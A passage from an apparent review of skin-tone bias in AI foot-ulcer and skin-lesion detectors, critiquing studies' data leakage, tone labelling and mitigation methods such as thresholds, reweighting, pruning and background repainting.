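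Wrong skin tone labels can hide a real gap in accuracy. Suppose a test set has 2,000 ulcers, 40 of them on dark skin, and a detector finds 90% of ulcers on light skin but only 70% on dark skin. Software labels 1,300 of the ulcers as dark skin, including 36 of the 40 that really are. Because the other 1,264 are on light skin, the detector would appear to find about 89% of ulcers on dark skin and 90% on light skin.

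| Group according to the software | Really on dark skin | Really on light skin | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark" | 36 | 1,264 | 89.4% |
| "Light" | 4 | 696 | 89.9% |

The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the measured gap is half a point, so a developer would probably conclude that the detector works equally well on both groups.

Wrong skin tone labels can also create an accuracy gap that skin tone didn't cause. If the photographs labeled "dark" are mostly dim ones, and the detector does worse on dim photographs, it will do worse on the "dark" group even if every patient has the same skin tone. Better lighting would fix this gap, but collecting more photographs of dark skin would not.

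Kalb and colleagues show how much the choice of method can change a result. They grouped the same predictions from a skin-lesion classifier by skin tone in three ways. With the first method, accuracy fell as skin got darker, at least over the four lightest classes. With the second, accuracy was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin. With the third, which differed from the second only in using arctan2, accuracy was lowest for the lightest skin and tended to rise as skin got darker. The finding by Reis and colleagues that their ulcer classifier did worst on light skin, which the next section examines, may also depend on the method used.

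Broad skin tone groups can also hide differences. When Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on harmless skin lesions, its scores differed more between Monk shades than between Fitzpatrick types. Only 38 of the 587 lesions were on skin of the two shades that stood out, the eighth and ninth, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

The contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin may be more useful to measure than skin tone. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Paxton, Kapo and colleagues, 2026) compared the ITA values of all the pixels in a lesion with those of the skin around it. Low contrast was associated with larger errors in outlining the lesion, while the patient's overall tone was only weakly associated with errors. However, most of the pictures showed skin types I and II, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of overall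 tone. A study of foot ulcers that recorded both contrast and tone could test whether dark skin makes ulcers harder to find mainly by lowering the contrast.

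## Are foot ulcers harder to detect on some skin tones?

Redness and early damage are harder for people to see on dark skin, and probably harder for software to detect. It is much less clear whether this also applies to open ulcers, which detectors look for. In the most direct test on foot ulcers, the reported results were worst on light skin, but the test's serious flaws make it weak evidence in either direction. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of skin disease.

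### How redness and dead tissue look on dark skin

Inflammation sends more blood to the skin. The blood vessels lie in the dermis, and most of the skin's melanin lies above them in the epidermis. On light skin the extra blood shows through as pink or red, while on dark skin the melanin hides much of the colour.

Diabetes Africa's *Diabetes footcare in dark skin tones* (2024), a handbook for clinicians, compares the common signs on different skin tones.

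| Sign | On light skin | On dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Erythema | Pink or red | Pink, red, purple or slightly darker than usual, and sometimes invisible |
| Dead tissue | Black, in clear contrast with the skin | Black with much less contrast; one dead toe first looked white |
| Staining from leaked blood | Reddish, like a bruise | Faint, and easy to mistake for ageing |
| Edge of a healing wound | Little visible change | Often a paler ring |
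| Healed skin | Pigment changes less noticeable | Often darker for a long time, sometimes with pale areas |

Some signs of ulcers on dark skin could cause a detector to make mistakes. A network trained mostly on photographs of red wounds with pink edges has had little chance to learn that a pale ring can surround an ulcer, or that a dark patch can be dead tissue.

According to Diabetes Africa, all ulcers become more visible once they expose flesh, whatever the skin tone. A punched-out ulcer in thick callus on the sole looks similar on dark and light skin because the outer layer of skin is thickest there, which makes the melanin underneath less visible. Skin tone should therefore affect detection most before the skin breaks or when the break is small, and least for a large open ulcer on the sole.

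In one of the handbook's examples, redness and swelling on light skin led to early detection of an ulcer between the toes. In a similar case on dark skin, the only colour change was subtle, and the skin had already softened and split by the time the ulcer was detected.

The handbook relies on clinical experience and selected cases, so it can't show how often clinicians miss these signs. Mölnlycke, which makes wound dressings, sponsored the handbook. Dhoonmoon, who co-wrote it, has written elsewhere that little research on skin care includes patients with dark skin.

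### What clinicians miss

One of the handbook's cases is a 51-year-old woman from north-west London. Dead tissue had started to spread across the top of her foot, and the professionals who had seen her earlier had overlooked it. Surgeons amputated the foot a few days later.

International criteria grade the severity of an infection partly by how far redness extends from the edge of the wound, so a clinician who follows them may underestimate the infection if the redness isn't visible. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Skin Pigmentation Impacts the Clinical Diagnosis of Wound Infection*, conclude that skin pigmentation affects diagnosis and propose imaging the bacteria instead. Visible signs are a weak guide on any skin, though. *Clinical and Economic Evidence Supporting the Value of Fluorescence Imaging*, a review that argues for such imaging, lists poor sensitivity as a limitation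 of clinical signs, especially in chronic wounds.

Clinicians can make up for poor visibility in ways that a detector can't. Diabetes Africa advises them to compare the two feet, feel for warmth and swelling, and ask the patient what has changed. It also advises using photographs for recording and monitoring rather than diagnosis, and avoiding fluorescent light, which can give dark skin a blue tone. A detector that receives a single photograph has no second foot to compare, no temperature data, and no control over the lighting.

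The best figures on doctors come from an experiment on diagnosing skin disease from photographs, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and Daneshjou, 2024). In it, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries looked at 364 images of 46 diseases and could suggest up to four diagnoses for each. Dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. That gap is about a tenth of the dermatologists' overall accuracy and a fifth of the primary care doctors'. Naming a skin disease is a different task from noticing a wound, so the gap may be a different size for foot ulcers.

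### How labels inherit what annotators miss

Detectors learn from photographs that people have labeled. If annotators miss a sign more often on dark skin, a detector can learn to miss it too.

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi et al., 2026) looked for this problem in SkinCon, a collection of skin disease photographs that annotators labelled for the presence or absence of 48 clinical signs. Removing near-duplicates left 1,176 images of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI). The study compared light- and dark-skin images of the same disease, so a different mix of diseases in the two groups could not explain the result.

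Annotators marked erythema much less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds are the share of images with a mark divided by the share without one. If annotators marked erythema on 60% of the images of a disease on light skin, the odds would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.17 would then make the odds on dark skin about 0.26, or a mark on about 20% of images.

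Annotators marked both darkened skin (odds ratio 6.2) and lightened skin (odds ratio 4.5) more often on dark skin. The team found no evidence of a difference for raised bumps and scaling, two signs that don't depend on colour. This makes it less likely that the annotators were less careful with images of dark skin.

The team then trained a network on these labels and applied it to images not used in training. Its predictions had an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although the team had not given it the patients' skin types. It must have learned the pattern from the images.

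Software for finding wrong labels did poorly at finding missed erythema. Li and colleagues tested three methods on images where the annotators had marked no erythema, and counted an image as a suspected omission if a separate caption mentioned it. They scored each method by how often it ranked a suspected omission above another image, where 0.5 is chance. The methods scored 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while a simple rule that used only the name of the disease scored 0.72. One method was three to four times as likely to flag an erythema label as wrong on dark skin as on light skin, and only about half as likely to flag a missing one. A developer who used it to correct the labels would make them more biased.

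The annotators may not have been wrong. If they had overlooked erythema on dark skin, the captions for the unmarked images should mention it more often on dark skin than on light. The odds ratio was 0.93, but the interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81 because only 109 images were usable. The dermatologists who checked the captions worked from the same photographs, so they may have missed the same signs. Some of the difference could also be real, for example if the dark-skinned patients were at a different stage of the disease.

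Infection labels are the most vulnerable to this problem. Redness is one of the main signs of infection, and a consultant physician and a diabetic foot specialist labelled the Part B photographs from the images alone. Boxes drawn around open ulcers are less vulnerable because the flesh is visible. Small or early ulcers on dark skin probably fall in between.

Ulcers that annotators miss also distort the measured accuracy. Suppose 100 dark-skinned feet each have one ulcer, and annotators draw a box around 85 of the ulcers. A detector finds 77 of these 85 and 3 of the 15 that the annotators missed. Its real sensitivity is 80%, but its measured sensitivity is 77 / 85, or 91%, and the three extra ulcers count as false alarms. Only a better reference standard, such as an examination of the foot, would reveal these errors in measurement.

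### A direct test on 2,224 patches

*Evaluating Skin Tone Fairness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Reis and colleagues, tests skin tone fairness on foot ulcers themselves. They surveyed ulcer classifiers and found none whose developers had considered skin tone when collecting the data or building the model.

The team pooled 2,224 patches from the Lancashire collections, 1,039 labelled as ulcers and 1,185 as normal. It trained three networks pretrained on ImageNet: VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The team used a random 80% of the patches for training and the rest for validation. The software made eight altered versions of each patch by rotating, shifting, zooming or brightening it.

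MobileNetV2 reached an accuracy of 80%, VGG16 93% and VGG19 97%. MobileNetV2 missed about a quarter of the ulcers. The team broke down the results by skin tone only for VGG19, using tone classes that software had estimated from the corners of each patch.

| Estimated skin tone | Patches | Ulcers missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 116 | 2 of 58 | 1 of 58 | 97% |
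| Light | 116 | 7 of 55 | 11 of 61 | 84% |
| Intermediate | 173 | 8 of 96 | 7 of 77 | 92% |
| Tan | 354 | 3 of 142 | 3 of 212 | 98% |
| Brown | 901 | 8 of 425 | 7 of 476 | 98% |
| Dark | 564 | 3 of 263 | 2 of 301 | 99% |

Sensitivity was 87% and the false alarm rate 18% on light skin, compared with about 98% and about 1% on the three darkest classes together. The share of ulcers is similar in most classes, so their F1 scores can be roughly compared. Reis and colleagues conclude that their network is less reliable for people with light and possibly intermediate skin. They suggest that ulcers stand out more clearly on very light skin, and that results for light skin may be worse because there are too few examples or because the boundaries between classes are unclear.

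This finding is the opposite of what the appearance of inflamed skin would suggest, and there are good reasons not to take it at face value.

### What the network learned to recognise

The labels may not separate ulcers from healthy skin. To combine the two collections, the team sorted the patches into the four DFUC2021 classes: infection, ischaemia, both or neither. The "neither" class contains healthy skin, healing ulcers, and ulcers without infection or ischaemia. The final dataset has only two classes, and the team apparently counted "neither" as normal.

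If so, the network learned to distinguish infected or ischaemic ulcers from everything else, and calling a clean, open ulcer normal counted as correct. A system that did this in a patient's home would give an all-clear to someone with a wound.

The 97% score also looks too good for this task. The winner of the 2021 challenge had a macro F1 score of only 0.62 when sorting similar patches into the four classes. Using two classes makes the task easier, but 97% is still surprising for a standard network trained on fewer than 2,000 original patches.

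### Repeated wounds and unclear counts

Leakage could explain some of the high score. The Part B data the team used already contained altered copies of the same ulcers, including enlarged ones. The team split the patches at random rather than by patient, so copies of one wound could easily end up in both the training and validation sets. The team also used the validation patches to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep, so those patches were not an untouched test.

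The gains from augmentation are also odd. VGG19's F1 score was 70% on the original patches. Each of the five kinds of alteration added two to four points when used alone, for a total of 17, but using all five together added 27, raising the score to 97%. The combined gain can exceed the sum of the separate ones, but altered copies of validation patches in the training set would have the same effect. The paper describes splitting the data before augmenting it, which should have prevented this.

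The counts in the table also don't match the design. A fifth of 2,224 patches is about 445, yet the table covers all 2,224. This could have happened because the team calculated the counts from the percentages, as the paper's formulas show. For VGG19, 97% of 1,039 ulcers is 1,008, the number of ulcers the paper reports as found. The overall counts for the other two networks also follow from their rounded percentages.

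The team may have tested VGG19 on all the patches, including the four-fifths it had trained on, or it may have measured the percentages on the 445 validation patches and scaled the counts up. In the second case, the light group would have only about 23 patches, with about four errors, and the very light group would have about one error in 23. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

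The difference between the light group and the three darkest groups would be too large to be chance if every patch were independent. But the Lancashire collections have about three patches per ulcer, so four errors could come from one or two difficult wounds.

### Few of the "dark" patches show dark skin

The skin tone labels are the most serious problem for the comparison. The software classified 82% of the patches as tan or darker, but probably fewer than 5% of this hospital trust's photographs show darker skin.

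If 5% of these patches (about 110) show darker skin, at least 94% of the 1,819 patches in the three darkest classes would show light skin in shadow, the inflamed border of a wound, or background. The F1 scores of 98% and 99% for those classes would then mostly reflect performance on light-skinned feet.

The results therefore don't rule out a large gap in sensitivity on skin that really is dark. The three classes contain 830 ulcers, of which the network missed 14. If, for example, 50 of the 830 were on dark skin, sensitivity on dark skin could be anywhere from 72% (if those 50 included all 14 misses) to 100% (if they included none). The published table doesn't show where in that range the true figure would lie.

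The team also converted every patch to greyscale before training, which removes most of what makes a red wound visible on dark skin. The usual conversion adds about 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue to get a single brightness value.

| | Red, green, blue | Grey value | Difference from ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 150, 60, 55 | 86 | |
| Light skin | 224, 180, 160 | 191 | 105 |
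| Dark skin | 100, 70, 55 | 77 | 9 |

The ulcer on dark skin differs from its surroundings by 50 in the red value, but by only 9 in greyscale. A network can still use texture and the shape of the wound's edge, but converting images to greyscale should reduce accuracy most on dark skin. Yet the network did best on the patches labelled dark, which is easier to explain if few of them show dark skin.

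The enlarged copies in Part B may have produced part of the pattern. Their corners lie closer to the wound's inflamed border, so they would tend to fall into the darker classes. They would also be more likely to have a near-identical image of the same wound in the training set, which would make the darker classes look easier. This is a guess, but anyone with the data could check it by counting the copies in each class.

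The study therefore gives little reason to believe that ulcers are harder to detect on light skin, or that detectors work well on dark skin. It could easily be repeated with the photographs kept in colour, the data split by patient, every open ulcer counted as an ulcer, and skin tone judged by people from the whole photograph.

### A review that reverses the result

In their systematic review, Alhasson and Alharbi cite the study by Reis and colleagues as evidence that performance differs between skin tones. They then state that models perform poorly on people with darker skin because the training data represent them badly, but Reis and colleagues reported the reverse.

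The claim may be true, but the study the review cites doesn't support it. Because the review covers 102 papers, readers could easily assume that several tests support the claim, but the study by Reis and colleagues is the only one in its tables that compares results by skin tone. Cassidy and colleagues studied a related question about foot wounds by training a system on light skin and testing it on dark skin.

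### Evidence from skin disease

Dermatology has far more images with skin type labels, so researchers there can run tests that foot ulcer collections don't yet allow. A common argument is that models must do worse on dark skin because most public images show light skin. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, is more cautious, noting that many public collections lean towards Fitzpatrick types I to III and that models trained on them might do worse on darker skin.

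In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues tested the idea on 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions. Only 13% of the images showed skin types V and VI. They used a VGG-16 network, from the same family as the networks Reis and colleagues used, to identify the condition in each image. Random guessing would be right about 0.9% of the time. The table shows the network's accuracy by skin type.

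| Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, random split | 15.8% | 16.9% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 15.5% |
| Only types I and II | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Only types III and IV | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Only types V and VI | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

When the network was trained on all skin types, accuracy showed no clear pattern across them. It was highest on type V, which had far fewer images than type II, so a small share of the training data doesn't always mean worse results. When the network was trained on only two neighbouring types, it was generally more accurate on the types closest to them. After training on types I and II, its accuracy was 15.9% on type III and 9.0% on type VI.

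The comparison has weaknesses. The mix of diseases differs between skin types, and 25 of the 114 conditions have no type VI images. Type V images may show conditions that are easier to recognise, which would explain why a network trained on types III and IV did much better on type V than on type II. The annotators' skin type labels were also rough, matching a dermatologist's exactly for between 25% and 59% of images, depending on the type.

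Contrast may explain errors better than skin type does. Paxton and colleagues found that low contrast was linked to errors in outlining a lesion across three quite different networks, whereas most correlations with overall skin tone were weaker than 0.2.

Many studies that find no gap between skin tones are too small to rule one out. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling*, a 2026 study of software that analyses skin in selfies, found no significant difference between dark skin and other skin tones for any of eight features. The dark-skin group had only 28 to 47 images per feature, however, and according to the paper, the result does not prove there is no gap. With 40 images and a true score of about 90% in the main group, a test would usually miss a gap smaller than about 15 percentage points. Ulcer photo collections include few images of dark skin,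 so tests using them would have the same problem.

### How far this carries over to feet

Some of the evidence from skin disease systems applies well to foot ulcers. Foot ulcer systems use the same families of networks, are usually pretrained on the same everyday photographs, and train on even fewer images of dark skin. They also learn from labels that people made by looking at pictures. If a network trained on skin disease learns that erythema is rarer on dark skin, one trained to recognise infected ulcers could learn the same.

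A dermatology network has to choose between 114 conditions, many of which differ only in colour or pattern on unbroken skin. An ulcer detector has to find a hole in the skin with a raised edge, a wet surface and often a rim of callus, and these cues depend less on skin tone. The accuracy gap between skin tones is therefore probably smaller for large open ulcers than for skin disease, and could be close to zero. It is likely to be larger for small ulcers, wounds with a dark base, and systems that also grade infection.

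The position of the ulcer may matter as much as the patient's skin tone. On a dark-skinned foot, a red wound stands out more on the paler sole than on top of a toe. Ischaemic ulcers are often on the tips of the toes or the outer side of the foot, and some have a dead, dark base. If detection depends on contrast, a detector would tend to miss the ulcers on dark skin that most urgently need a better blood supply. This is a prediction, because no foot ulcer study described here has reported results by both skin tone and position.

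Even a detector that is equally accurate on all skin tones might not help all patients equally, because a person usually decides how to act on its output. In a 2024 experiment, Groh and colleagues gave doctors suggestions from a deep learning system that they describe as fair. The suggestions raised the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary care doctors by more than a third, but the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew among the primary care doctors. They may have found it harder to judge when a suggestion about dark skin was right, though the overall figures aren't enough to confirm that. A general clinic that uses a detector to decide which patients to refer would be in a similar position, so testing the software alone could miss a gap that appears when staff use it.

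## Can a system trained on light skin be made to work on dark skin?

Developers can make such a system noticeably better on dark skin, but it is unclear whether it then works as well as on light skin. In the main experiment on wounds, a series of changes raised a network's score on darker skin by about a fifth, though most of the changes would probably have helped on any skin. Other remedies come from dermatology, where researchers have tested them on very few pictures of dark skin.

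### An experiment with wounds on darker skin

In 2024, Cassidy and colleagues trained a network to outline wounds using only pictures of lighter skin, then tested it on darker skin (Fitzpatrick types IV to VI). The 4,717 training pictures came from the Lancashire set DFUC2022 (3,893) and the Milwaukee set AZH (824). They checked progress during training on a validation set of another 1,180 pictures of lighter skin, most of them from FUSeg, the other Milwaukee set.

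The team had two test sets of pictures showing darker skin. One has 342 pictures with expert outlines, so the team could calculate Dice scores. The other has 342 pictures without outlines, 115 of them from the hospital in Saudi Arabia, and two clinicians rated the network's results on that set. Not every picture shows a foot, and one shows a pressure ulcer on the lower back.

Splitting the pictures by skin tone should also put all pictures of one patient in the same set, so the network is less likely to be tested on a foot it was trained on than after a random split.

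The starting point was HarDNet-DFUS, the winner of the 2022 challenge. Trained on lighter skin, it had a Dice score of 0.639 on the dark-skin test set and 0.718 on the light-skin validation set. On the dark-skin set, it missed about 33% of wound pixels and wrongly marked about 6% of non-wound pixels as wound.

### What each change added

The team changed the network in stages and called the result HarDNet-CWS. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

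| Change | Dice, dark test set | Dice, light validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.639 | 0.718 |
| Extra brightness channel | 0.665 | 0.713 |
| New normalisation and layer changes | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| Pretraining on synthetic wounds | 0.701 | 0.758 |
| Photographs of meat | 0.716 | 0.766 |
| Average of five models, with augmentation | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Average over flipped copies | 0.761 | – |

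The brightness channel is a fourth value for each pixel, alongside red, green and blue. The software computes brightness as a weighted sum of the three colours, divides it by the highest value in the picture, raises the result to the fifth power and rescales it to a maximum of 255. This increases contrast between bright pixels and reduces it between dim ones.

In the invented colours used earlier, the ulcer has a brightness of about 65 and the dark skin about 69. If that skin is the brightest thing in the picture, the new values are 196 and 255, so the difference grows from 4 to 59. But if a white sheet with a brightness of 250 is in the frame, both values fall below 1 and the wound is almost invisible in the channel. The adjustment should therefore help most when skin fills the picture.

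The team also swapped the usual weights for red and blue, which raised the score from 0.652 to 0.665. Adding a redness channel helped with an ordinary brightness channel but lowered the score with the exaggerated one.

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a similar range. The usual method, batch normalisation, uses the average and spread of several pictures together. Instance normalisation uses each picture's own average and spread. This removes much of the difference in contrast between pictures, but also some useful information. The team used each method for half of the channels in the first block of layers, and let the network learn its own mixture in the second block.

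The team also changed the step that turns negative results into zero, which erased the signal on dark skin in the earlier example. The new version multiplies negative results by a number the network learns. If that number were 0.2, the signal of −50 would become −10 instead of disappearing. The team then spread the layers more evenly between blocks. It reports only combined scores for all these layer changes, so their separate effects are unknown.

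The synthetic wounds came from two image generators trained on DFUC2022. The team trained the network first on about 15,000 generated pictures, then on real ones.

The team also collected 363 pictures of raw and cooked meat from the web because the texture resembles that of wounds, and used outlines drawn by its own best network as labels. Training on these pictures raised the Dice score on dark skin by 0.015. The team didn't test the same number of pictures of something else, so it is unclear whether the resemblance to wounds matters.

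The last two steps average several outputs to cancel out some of their errors. The team trained five models on different parts of the data, with random changes to the pictures, and averaged their outputs. It then ran the models on flipped copies of each test picture and averaged those outputs too.

### How much of the gain is about skin tone?

Two-thirds of the total gain of 0.122 came from the last four rows of the table. Synthetic pictures, extra textures and averaging are general methods, and the light-skin validation score rose by 0.070 over the same steps. The original 2022 winner also averaged five models and used flipped copies, but the starting network in this comparison apparently did neither. Part of the gain therefore comes from methods that were applied only to the new network.

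The brightness channel and the layer changes, however, together raised the score on dark skin by 0.041 and lowered it on light skin by 0.009, as one would expect if low contrast was part of the problem. These changes also fit the advice of Paxton and colleagues, who studied skin lesions and recommend that developers concentrate on those with low contrast. The result is the best evidence in the experiment that a change helped dark skin in particular, though the way the team chose its designs weakens it.

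### Why the gap remains unmeasured

The starting scores of 0.718 and 0.639 differ by 0.079. The team compares its final scores, 0.778 on light skin and 0.761 on dark, and finds a difference of only 0.017. The two sets aren't directly comparable, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the changes closed most of the gap.

Milwaukee supplied about four-fifths of the pictures in each set, so their sources are broadly similar, but Lancashire supplied a fifth of the dark test set and none of the light validation set. The light score is probably also too high, because the team used the light pictures to decide which version of a network to keep. The network may also have trained on some of the wounds in the light validation set, because AZH and FUSeg overlap. It did not train on the wounds in the dark test set, because the team had removed the dark pictures from both collections.

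In the final comparison, the dark score of 0.761 includes averaging over flipped copies, while the light score of 0.778 apparently doesn't. Before that averaging, the difference was 0.029 rather than 0.017. Training five models in this way also usually changes which pictures are used for validation, so the scores of 0.778 and 0.718 may come from different pictures.

The team could have made a better comparison using FUSeg, which has 795 usable pictures of lighter skin and 190 of darker skin, all from one clinic. They could have trained a network without any pictures from that clinic, then compared its scores on the two groups. This would have largely removed differences between hospitals, though not differences in wound size and type.

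### Choosing designs by their test scores

Cassidy and colleagues report scores on the dark-skin test for 16 versions of the network, including the starting one, and they built each stage on the version that did best on that test. Some of those versions will have come out best partly by chance. If Dice scores vary between pictures by about 0.25, as they did between two experts, an average over 342 pictures has a standard error of about 0.014. Several of the differences between stages in the table are about that size. Testing every version on the same pictures cancels part of this error, but the team appears to have trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs remain.

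The team would have chosen differently if it had relied on validation scores from light skin. Before synthetic wounds were added, the version with the highest validation score (0.723) had ordinary brightness and redness channels and none of the layer changes. It scored 0.663 on the dark-skin test, compared with 0.680 for the version the team chose. However, results on light skin are a poor guide to what works on dark skin, so it would be sounder to use some of the dark-skin pictures for choosing designs and keep the rest for a single final test.

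Both generators that made the synthetic wounds were trained on pictures that are also in the dark test set. One was trained on all of DFUC2022, including the 68 pictures that the team later put in that test set, and the other on the training half, which supplied some of those 68. The synthetic wounds may therefore resemble part of the test set, and the network's training was not strictly limited to light skin.

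This leak probably had a small effect. For it to explain the whole 0.021 gain at that step, scores on those 68 pictures would have had to rise by about 0.11 on average. The light validation set, which has no pictures from DFUC2022, also improved by more than the dark test set. Still, the team could settle the question by repeating the step with a generator trained without the test pictures.

One error works in the opposite direction, by lowering the score. In 14 of the 342 test pictures, the expert outline was blank although a wound was clearly visible, so a network that marked the wound correctly would score 0. If all 14 scored 0, the average for the other 328 would be 0.794. The pictures of light skin may well contain the same mistakes, so correcting both sets wouldn't necessarily change the gap.

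Luck and leakage are unlikely to explain a gain as large as 0.122, but they could easily explain why one brightness formula did better than another.

### What the clinicians thought

Two clinicians from different hospitals rated the outlines from one to five stars without knowing which network had drawn them. They gave four or five stars to the starting network's outlines on 87% to 93% of pictures, depending on the rater and the test set, and to the new network's outlines on 96% to 97%. The largest change was on the pictures without expert outlines, where one rater's share of five-star ratings rose from 70% to 91%.

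These ratings are much more favorable than the Dice scores. Clinicians were satisfied with about nine in ten outlines from a network that missed a third of the wound pixels. The outlines may be good enough for most purposes, but when nearly all of them get top marks, it is hard to tell a good network from a better one.

The ratings also put a limit on how many wounds each network missed entirely. The clinicians were to leave a picture unrated if the network had marked nothing on a visible wound, and the percentages match counts out of all 342 pictures, which suggests that unrated pictures were included. On the set with expert outlines, one clinician gave the new network four or five stars on 330 pictures, so by that clinician's ratings it missed the wound entirely on at most 12 (3.5%). The same limit for the starting network is 24 (7%). Many of the pictures are close-ups of wounds, so this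 is weak evidence that the network would find a small ulcer in a photograph of a whole foot. The clinicians also rated no pictures of lighter skin.

Cassidy and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with essentially the same results. They used the network again in *Gaussian Random Fields as an Abstract Representation of Patient Metadata* (2025), which used 1,142 wound photographs from 308 patients, nearly all showing foot ulcers. Its patient table lists sex and wound type but not skin tone, so it provides no evidence on this question.

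### A different threshold for each skin type

Dermatology researchers have tried several more general remedies. None of the studies described below used photographs of foot ulcers.

The simplest remedy is to keep the network unchanged and adjust the score above which it marks part of an image as diseased. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) applies this to outlining psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease. The researchers trained three networks without information about skin tone, then used a separate set of pictures to choose the best threshold for each Fitzpatrick type. On type VI, the darkest, this raised Dice scores by up to 24%, 18% and 11% for the three networks. Results on lighter skin need not suffer, because each type has its own threshold.

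The method should work when a network can tell diseased from healthy skin but gives lower scores on dark skin, as with the ulcers scoring 0.65 and 0.45. It can't help when the network doesn't respond to the wound at all. The extra false alarms matter more when screening healthy feet than when outlining a known disease.

The system also needs the patient's skin type. The researchers argue that this is now easy to get, because software trained on the public Fitzpatrick17k collection identifies it with more than 95% accuracy. But that figure depends on the collection's labels, which are rough, so a foot clinic would do better to use a skin-type chart.

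### Giving rare skin tones more weight

Reweighting makes errors on under-represented groups count for more during training. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, tested it on three networks that classify skin lesions. Weighting by skin type raised accuracy on type VI from 25% to 75% in one network and from 25% to 50% in another, but lowered it from 50% to 25% in the third. The test set had only four type VI pictures, so each change reflects only one or two pictures. On type IV, with 56 pictures, accuracy fell slightly for two networks and stayed the same for the other.

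The team also treated skin tone as continuous. It measured how far the ITA values in each picture were from those of a typical picture, and gave more weight to pictures that were further away. This weakened the link between accuracy and the amount of training data in several comparisons and strengthened it in others.

Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, extended the idea by giving more weight to tones on which the network made more mistakes. They used two collections and four networks, and trained each network five times. This continuous method mostly kept gaps the same or narrowed them, though its results on MobileNetV2 were inconsistent. It usually reduced accuracy less than weighting by group did. Weighting by group was unstable, and it widened the sensitivity gap for two of the networks when the team divided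 skin into six groups.

The same study reports that the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups rose from 10.4 to 16.6 percentage points when the team used six skin-tone groups instead of three. The researchers think this suggests that broad groups hide differences, but chance would also produce much of the increase. Even if a network were equally accurate on all skin, the measured gap between the best and worst of six groups would be about 1.5 times as large as for three groups of the same size, and smaller groups would widen it further.

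Both studies estimate skin tone from pixels, so they may give extra weight to badly lit photographs rather than to rare skin tones. In the study with Dehghani, accuracy fell as ITA rose from 60° to 120°, but an angle above 90° means the pixels are bluish, which suggests that lighting or image processing affected the color.

### Removing the parts that respond to skin

In *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) pruned a network, which means deleting parts of it. They removed channels that respond moderately across most of a picture, assuming these track the skin, and kept channels that respond strongly in a small area, which is probably the lesion. The method needs no skin tone labels for training.

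Deleting 229 such channels from one network reduced the gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same (78% before, 79% after), and the network needed about 16% less memory. In a transformer, the best version reduced the gap from 7.4 to 6.2 points, but another version widened it to almost 10. The published tables give the gaps but not the sensitivity for each group, so it isn't clear whether sensitivity rose for dark skin or fell for light skin.

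The assumption may not hold for feet. A photograph of a foot also shows toes, bedding and the floor, and the skin around an ulcer has useful signs such as callus. Deleting channels that respond to skin could remove some of the contrast that makes the wound visible.

### Repainting the skin around a lesion

Overlay methods keep the lesion and change the skin around it. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a melanoma classifier on pictures in which software had repainted the surrounding skin in tones from type I to type VI. When they changed only the background of test pictures, the ordinary classifier changed its answer 19.8% of the time and the new one 5.4%. On the original test pictures, which showed mostly light skin, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 84.8% and the new one's was 83.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

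The benefit almost vanished on real dark skin. Out of 100 pictures, the new classifier got about 66 right and the ordinary one about 64. A third classifier, trained on all 6,998 available pictures instead of a balanced subset of 1,548, got about 82 right. In the synthetic test, random backgrounds that didn't look like skin worked as well as realistic skin tones. The method therefore seems to teach a network to ignore the background rather than to learn how a lesion looks on dark skin.

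Attia and Mukherjee also report accuracy on the 63 pictures of dark skin that were statistically similar to the training data. The ordinary classifier got 81% of these right, which they consider a fairer measure. By the same figures, it got only 13 of the other 37 right, and a clinic would have to treat those patients too.

They suggest that the method would transfer directly to pressure injuries and infected wounds, but this is doubtful because erythema, the redness around an infected wound, lies in the skin that the software repaints. The software would either remove this sign of infection or keep it as part of the wound, leaving a light-skinned patient's pink border on dark skin.

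The researchers rejected image generators partly because a generator would have to learn from pictures of dark skin, which are in short supply. In the wound experiment, the synthetic ulcers made from DFUC2022 improved results more on light skin than on dark skin.

### Adding photographs of dark skin

More varied photographs avoid these difficulties because they show real wounds. The skin disease experiment by Groh, Harris and colleagues is indirect evidence that adding such photographs would help.

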